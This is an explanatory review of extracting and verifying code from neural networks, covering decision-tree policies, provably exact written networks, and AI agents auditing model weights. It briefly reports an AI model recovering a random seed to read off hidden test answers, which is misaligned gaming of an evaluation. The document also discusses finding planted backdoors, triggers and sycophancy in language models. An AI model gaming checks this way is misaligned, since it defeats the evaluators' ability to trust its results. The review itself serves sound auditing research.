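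The researchers fixed it by adding one branch at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in those states. Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The proof only has to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument applies again after each return. This kind of repair is much easier than changing a classifier weight in a frequency-ranking program, because the new branch affects only the states it tests for.

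Trees don't always match the network's performance. On a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, while the network scored 4,189. A tree of that size is also hard to read.

#### How far the proofs reach

A policy can be safe for a few steps and fail later. In cart-pole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, Bastani and colleagues proved their tree safe for only ten steps, using simplified physics. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) extracted new cart-pole trees with VIPER's method and chose three with nearly perfect average scores. They could prove all three safe for ten steps but none for 200. One of the trees failed on just 12 of 100 million random starting states, so 1,000 test runs would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of exposing the fault.

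König and colleagues verify a tree by tracking boxes of possible states. Each branch compares a single measurement with a threshold, so it splits a box into two smaller boxes. The verifier determines which action the tree takes in each one and calculates which states the system could reach next. If a box leads to an unsafe state, the method traces back to earlier states and trains the tree further from there.

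They applied this extra training to policies that had been decision trees from the start. On cart-pole, the average number of steps they could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. No tree was proved safe for all 200 steps, mainly because the verifier ran out of memory. In another task, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, 53 of 60 training runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every starting position. The average score in that task rose from 84 to 92, so training for a proof doesn't always lower the score. The proofs in both tasks depend on an accurate model of the physics, which engineers often don't have.

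#### When the network still runs

Some researchers verify a program but keep using the network, so the gap remains. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) extracted decision trees from networks that steer five simulated drones towards three targets. The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. A model checker calculated that the trees had a 0.3% probability of a collision and a 43.8% probability of capturing all three targets. In simulations of the networks, the figures were 0.2% and 48.2%.

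Farooq and Iqbal also derive an upper limit on the probability that drones flown by the networks collide. A policy acts many times in each run, so they add the disagreement rate once for each of the 200 steps: $0.003 + 200 \times 0.021 \approx 4.2$. A probability can't exceed 1, so this limit is useless, and the evidence that the networks are safe comes from the simulations. If the drones used the trees instead, the collision result would apply more directly, but the drones would probably complete fewer missions. The result would still be an estimate rather than a guarantee, because the calculation relies on sampled behaviour for the neighbouring drones.

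A limit on lost reward is more informative if it accounts for how much each disagreement between code and network reduces the reward. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) does this for rules extracted from a neural policy and written in the logic language Prolog. The policy plays a game about finding a key and opening a door, which has only 16,944 reachable states, so the reward lost through each disagreement can be calculated exactly. The resulting limit was typically about 13,700 times tighter than one that assumes the worst for every disagreement.

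The method then edits the rules, keeping each edit only if it raises the calculated reward. The final programs played optimally with all fifteen random seeds. When the network's training was cut short, the programs did better than the network every time. On cart-pole, however, they scored lower than VIPER's trees. The cart-pole rules compare one measurement at a time with a threshold, so they can represent a sloping boundary between two actions only as a staircase of small steps. Garrido-Merchán proves that the number of rules needed for such a boundary grows exponentially with the number of measurements. Running the program is therefore practical only for tasks that a reasonably short program can do well.

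### Writing the weights from a specification

The gap also disappears if the network is built from code. Tracr compiles RASP programs into weights, and language models can now write weights from a description in plain English. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) ask when such a network is provably exact. A language model receives a specification and the network's layout, then writes a Python program that sets every weight without using training data.

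The researchers proved 12 of 15 networks exact on a declared domain. One of the 12 needed a correction first, because the model had written a constant as 4 instead of 5, which made every day of the week off by one. Of the other three, one calculates income tax to within $1.90, and two do tasks that have no exact answer.

Unlike most of the proofs discussed so far, these apply to the rounded arithmetic that computers actually use. Nearly all the networks have weights that are integers or short binary fractions, so each layer's calculations can be rescaled to whole numbers. The 32-bit format represents every whole number up to $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, exactly. If every neuron satisfies

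$$\sum_j |w_j x_j| + |b| \le 2^{24}$$

in these rescaled units, no partial sum ever needs rounding, and the order of the additions makes no difference. This rules out the faults that Szász and colleagues built into their digit-recognition networks, as long as the hardware uses standard 32-bit arithmetic or better.

The simple weights also make large sets of possible inputs manageable. One network checks whether a 16-digit card number is valid, which has 10 million billion possible inputs. But only 145 different internal states can arise as the proof adds one digit at a time, so the proof took a tenth of a second. Another network finds shortest paths in a graph and is exact only for distances up to 4,096. The researchers correctly predicted that on a path with edges of length 5, it would first go wrong at the 820th edge, where the distance reaches 4,100.

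The researchers then gave 30 new specifications to fresh sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 and proved 25 of the resulting networks exact. The other five calculate tax, and their error never exceeded 11 cents in tests at every whole dollar of income up to $2 million. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed single weights in exact networks. The proof methods caught every change that broke exactness, while random tests with 20,000 inputs missed 7.4% of them.

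None of these networks is a transformer, and the method can't explain a network that already exists. An error in the specification carries over into the network, and the proof won't reveal it. A network can also fail without warning outside its declared domain. For example, the shortest-path network outputs 4,096 for every distance above 4,096. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that running ordinary code is simpler for a rule that stands alone. They suggest using written networks where hardware accepts only networks, where a model has to combine exact and learned parts, or where researchers need a network whose correct explanation they already know.

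## Which bugs could be caught in a large language model?

None of the methods described so far turns a whole large language model into readable code. Testing, debugging and static analysis could catch a fault in such a model only if someone can define the fault precisely and extract code that still contains it. The difficulty of each step varies greatly with the kind of fault.

### Faults and tools

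The last column of this table separates faults that researchers have found in extracted code from uses that only seem feasible.

| Fault | Specification needed | Tool that fits | Found in extracted code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing output label | Every answer the task can require | Range analysis or a solver | Yes: a histogram program that can't answer 7 |
| Wrong boundary or length case | The right answer for every input up to a stated length | Exhaustive tests or a solver | Yes: a sorting program that fails on six 3s |
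| Unhandled input | Which inputs are allowed, and what should happen to the rest | Static analysis of default branches | Inference only |
| Reliance on an irrelevant feature | What the answer must not depend on | Data-flow analysis, or tests that change only that feature | Yes: formulas for counting a node's edges that also depended on the colours of nodes |
| Numerical fault | The required accuracy and the arithmetic in use | A verifier that models rounding | Only in code that writes out the arithmetic, such as SoftSign |
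| Hidden trigger | Which text must never change the answer | Static search for rarely used branches | Inference only, though AI agents have found planted triggers by other means |
| Dishonest or harmful behaviour | Nobody has a complete one | Tests of partial properties, plus human judgement | No |

The tools have worked best on tasks where the right answer is a number or a sorted list. A language model could have similar bugs in narrow skills such as counting items in a list or closing the right number of brackets.

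Static analysis should be good at finding unhandled inputs, because a program's default branch shows what happens to any input the other branches don't cover. The examples so far come from networks that a language model wrote from a specification. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe one that looks for genes in DNA and treats any unknown letter as lying outside a gene, without giving a warning.

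Numerical faults may matter more in language models than in the small networks, since language models usually run at 16-bit precision or lower. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' shortest-path network is correct for distances up to 4,096 in 32-bit arithmetic, but in the common 16-bit format it can make an error at the first edge. If that edge has length 5, the network has to store 4,096 − 5 = 4,091, which the format can't represent because it holds only even numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. A readable program would probably just contain "subtract 5", which hides the fault.

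Random testing has little chance of finding a hidden trigger. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 127 trillion three-token phrases, and trying them all at a million per second would take four years. In the extracted code, a trigger might stand out as a branch that almost no input reaches, unless pruning had removed it.

### The case for extracting code at scale

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that a neural network is a good way to discover an algorithm but doesn't have to be what runs in the end. It proposes using automated interpretability tools to extract the algorithms and knowledge a network has learned, then having AI rewrite them as ordinary code with a proof that the code meets its specification. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a short, well-understood program can check it. People therefore wouldn't have to trust the AI that found the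 proof, and the theorem would hold however intelligent that AI was. Tegmark later worked on MIPS with Michaud and colleagues, and their binary adder, with its proof in Dafny, is a small example of this approach.

Later proposals depend less on reading networks. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) asks for a mathematical model of how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or bounds the risk that it doesn't. The system could submit a plan or a controller for the verifier to check instead of the network's weights. It would then no longer matter whether extracted code matches the network, as is also true when the extracted code runs in the network's place. The main difficulty would be getting the model of the world right, because a proof based on a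 wrong model may not protect anyone.

People wrote the compact proofs described earlier for one small task at a time, but AI systems now write machine-checked proofs on a large scale. The amount of work these methods require is therefore a weaker objection than it used to be. In October 2026, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced it in 24 days and exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Writing candidate programs has also become cheap. The programs in the library that Hayes and colleagues used to imitate attention heads cost about nine cents each.

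Even when proofs take little effort to produce, they need a specification. The agents had to prove the classification theorem, whose statement mathematicians had already agreed on. Nobody has written a comparable specification for most of what a language model does.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Another way to reduce the labour is to train networks that are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned each model to a small circuit that could still do a simple task, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. At the same level of performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models.

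In a small language model, one circuit determines whether a nested list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far, so a long list dilutes the signal. By reading this mechanism, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would close too few brackets on long lists. The D-RASP program for nested brackets avoids this fault by comparing its averages with the share of the start marker, which shrinks at the same rate as they do when the text gets longer.

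However, sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A company is unlikely to replace its best model with a much weaker readable one. Gao and colleagues' early attempt to link sparse models to ordinary ones is more relevant to auditing existing models.

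### Language models as decompilers and reviewers

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could read, write and repair the weights of other networks without training them, which the paper calls *weight-space programming*. Goworek and colleagues followed up on this work with their Breakout decompilations.

Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the original experiments differ a lot in strength. Astra correctly named the games that four small networks had been trained to play, but the prompt included the meaning of each input channel. In three small transformers, it used a method that Elhage and colleagues had already published to find the attention heads that copy earlier text, and its lists exactly matched those found by measurement. According to Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights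 to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Astra read raw weights directly in the game experiment but used Python to analyse the transformers.

The best-known result is a repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself until it reaches its token limit. On a set of maths problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra traced the repetition to a pattern of activity that the MLPs in two layers write to the residual stream, and removed that pattern by editing 0.016% of the model's weights. The share of answers that reached the limit fell to 33%, and accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

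Astra worked much like a programmer with a debugger. Wang, Hsu and colleagues explain in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (2026) that the prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem, and that Astra first confirmed it from the model's outputs. Astra then compared short examples with and without repetition to find the pattern. Wang, Hsu and colleagues also show that the edit is equivalent to a form of *activation steering*, an existing technique that pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction. The result is therefore better evidence that an AI can debug a model by running it than that it can find a bug by reading the weights. Astra made one attempt at each limit on model runs. With up to 25 runs instead of 50, accuracy reached only 14.1%.

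#### Finding planted faults

Takehi and colleagues also asked Astra which of two language models was *sycophantic*, meaning it tells users what they want to hear. Astra failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. Once it could see where the models' attention went on texts it chose, it identified the sycophantic model in all three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

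Moreira and Lumburovska (2026), in *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?*, ran a broader test on models with 360 million to 1.7 billion weights. AI agents analysed the weights in Python, and in some versions of the tasks they could also run the models up to 25 times or see their attention patterns. One task was to choose between two nearly identical models, only one of which had a planted backdoor. Other tasks were to name the trigger phrase and to pick out a sycophantic model. In these results, 0 means no better than guessing without the weights and 100 is perfect:

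| Agent | Picking the backdoored model | Naming the trigger | Picking the sycophantic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.0 | 84.8 | 49.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.0 | 49.6 | 66.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 49.9 | 37.9 | 42.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31.5 | 12.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (thinking on) | 44.0 | 0.0 | 31.0 |

Only one task involved removing a backdoor, and the first four agents all scored above 93 on it. Scoring that high required disabling the trigger while keeping the model's maths accuracy. Across the whole benchmark, runs with GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.61 on average, so this kind of review is cheap enough to repeat many times.

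There were only four to ten scored tasks of each kind, and each agent tried each task once, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The agents also knew what kind of fault to look for, and in two of the three kinds of task they had a clean model for comparison. An outside reviewer of a released model often lacks both advantages, but the company that trained it has earlier versions and can study what changed. *WeightBench* (2026) includes a similar task, in which an agent has to use the change in a model's weights to work out what fine-tuning taught it, without running the model.

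#### Checking the reviewer

An AI reviewer can calculate correctly and still misinterpret the result. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of small image classifiers as text, with no tools. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of everyday images, Claude correctly found that the outputs fall into two groups, vehicles and animals. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs. Claude still found the two groups in their new places, but it named the outputs in the dataset's usual order, so its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong.

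Another network recognised types of land in satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Claude described it as a classifier of animal photos and labelled the output for trees "frog". Language models that decompile ordinary software make similar mistakes when they invent names. Renumbering the outputs is an easy way to test an AI-written explanation, because each name should move with its output. Claude might also have done better with tools, since following about 125,000 weights by hand may not be feasible for any reader.

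Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, tested Astra on 1,461 problems about building, changing and analysing small networks, and gave it tools to run Python and execute a network up to 50 times. Astra solved all 448 problems whose answer followed from the weights alone, but only 514 of the 742 (69%) whose answer depended on real data it couldn't see. One task was to decide which of ten proposed repairs would restore a damaged classifier's accuracy. In the versions with proposals closest to the pass mark, Astra solved 2 of 27 problems.

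In the failures that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani examined, Astra had relied on an assumption without checking it properly. For example, it had to merge pairs of similar-looking breeds into single classes by rewriting a classifier's last layer. It averaged the two breeds' weights in all ten cases, and every attempt failed. A photo shows only one of the breeds, so averaging lowers the merged class's score and lets another class score higher. Taking the larger of each pair of weights works for eight of the ten networks, and Astra found this rule after the researchers told it that the layer's inputs are never negative.

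These limits are changing quickly. On 30 of the problems, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved 29 and the original solved 13. The researchers chose problems on which the original did worst, which exaggerates the gap, but the newer model still solved many that the original couldn't.

A right answer isn't always evidence of a good review. In early versions of some tasks, Astra tried to recover the random seed used to generate a network's initial weights, and it succeeded in 15 of 25 attempts. In one case it used the regenerated weights to read off the hidden answers. Reviews are therefore more useful when they produce something others can check, such as a trigger phrase to try on the model or a proof to run through a checker.

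### Honesty, knowledge and program size

Better reviewers still need to know what counts as a fault. Sorting can be specified in one line, but honesty is much harder to define. Whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, and researchers have no agreed way to read a model's beliefs from its variables. The same list of dangerous doses can help a nurse or a poisoner, so whether it is harmful depends on circumstances outside the program.

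Parts of honesty can be made precise. A sycophantic model shifts its answers towards the user's opinion, so a test can check that a model's answer to "Is 91 prime?" doesn't change when the user adds "I think it is". This avoids the oracle problem, because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. But a model that wrongly says yes both times (91 is 7 × 13) passes the test, and so does one that tells every user the same lie.

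Even correct behaviour may have no short program, and facts are the clearest case. If a model knows $n$ unrelated facts, each with $k$ equally likely answers, a program that reproduces them all needs on average at least about

$$n \log_2 k \text{ bits}$$

A million facts with a thousand possible answers each would take about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to store, however good the extraction method was. A table of these facts would be long but easy to check against a reliable reference. Code that judges which of two sentences sounds more natural would be harder to check, because the judgment may depend on a huge number of small regularities and there is no reference to compare it with.

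Program size is already a problem during extraction. Huang and colleagues start from an exact translation whose length grows exponentially with the number of layers. It is about 16 million lines long for their four-layer network, and GPT-2 small has 12 layers, with three times as many heads in each. Pruning in stages avoids writing out the full translation, but nobody knows how short the program could become while still matching GPT-2 on varied text. The method also relies on a way of encoding positions that most newer language models don't use.

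### The selection problem

Better tools may reduce the size of the extracted code and the effort of extracting it. But the networks that yield readable code may be the ones that least need checking. In their main results, Huang and colleagues could decompile most of the networks that generalised to longer inputs but none of the others, which they suggest rely on tangled mechanisms that don't resemble programs. Auditors particularly want to examine networks that have learned a shortcut instead of a general rule.

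Suppose that 80 of 100 networks are sound and 20 rely on shortcuts, and that extraction works on 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the others. An auditor would get 74 programs, only two of them from networks that rely on shortcuts. Even a perfect analysis of all 74 would miss the other 18 such networks, because no code was extracted from them.

One reply is to treat a failed extraction as a warning. This could work for small networks, but it would produce some false alarms, because Huang and colleagues also failed to decompile several networks that generalised well. It would be useless for large language models at present, because extraction would fail on all of them.

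The problem also depends on the method. Huang and colleagues look for a short program, and their replacement for layer normalisation tends to work better in networks that generalise, so their method favours those networks. Methods that transcribe a network's steps can preserve its mistakes. Transformer Programs keep the bad rules a network has learned, and in Goworek and colleagues' experiments, language models accurately decompiled Breakout networks that played badly. But Transformer Programs require special training, and the Breakout networks had unusually tidy weights.

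AI reviewers may also find it easiest to review the networks least like a deployed language model. Astra solved all 478 of Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's problems about networks whose weights a program had written, and 241 of its 243 failures involved trained weights.

### Checking one behaviour at a time

An auditor could find a bug in a model without decompiling all of it. They could choose a narrow behaviour with a clear specification, such as matching brackets or comparing two dates, and extract code for the components that seem responsible. They could then look for an input for which the code violates the specification, and try it on the full model. The code can be approximate because it is only used to find inputs to test.

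Proving that a narrow behaviour is correct is harder. Somani's verified circuit for closing quotations shows that a proof is possible in a model the size of GPT-2 small, but the full model also had a backup route that the proof didn't cover. Attention-head programs leave out even more, since they describe which tokens a head attends to but not what it copies from them. A proof about one component can't rule out a fault elsewhere that overrides that component's output.

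For many narrow tasks, such as sorting a list or adding up a bill, a language model can call ordinary code, which programmers can test and verify without extracting anything. The model still has to decide when to call the code, what to pass to it and whether to report the result accurately. Extraction would be most valuable for these decisions, but they are much harder to specify than sorting.
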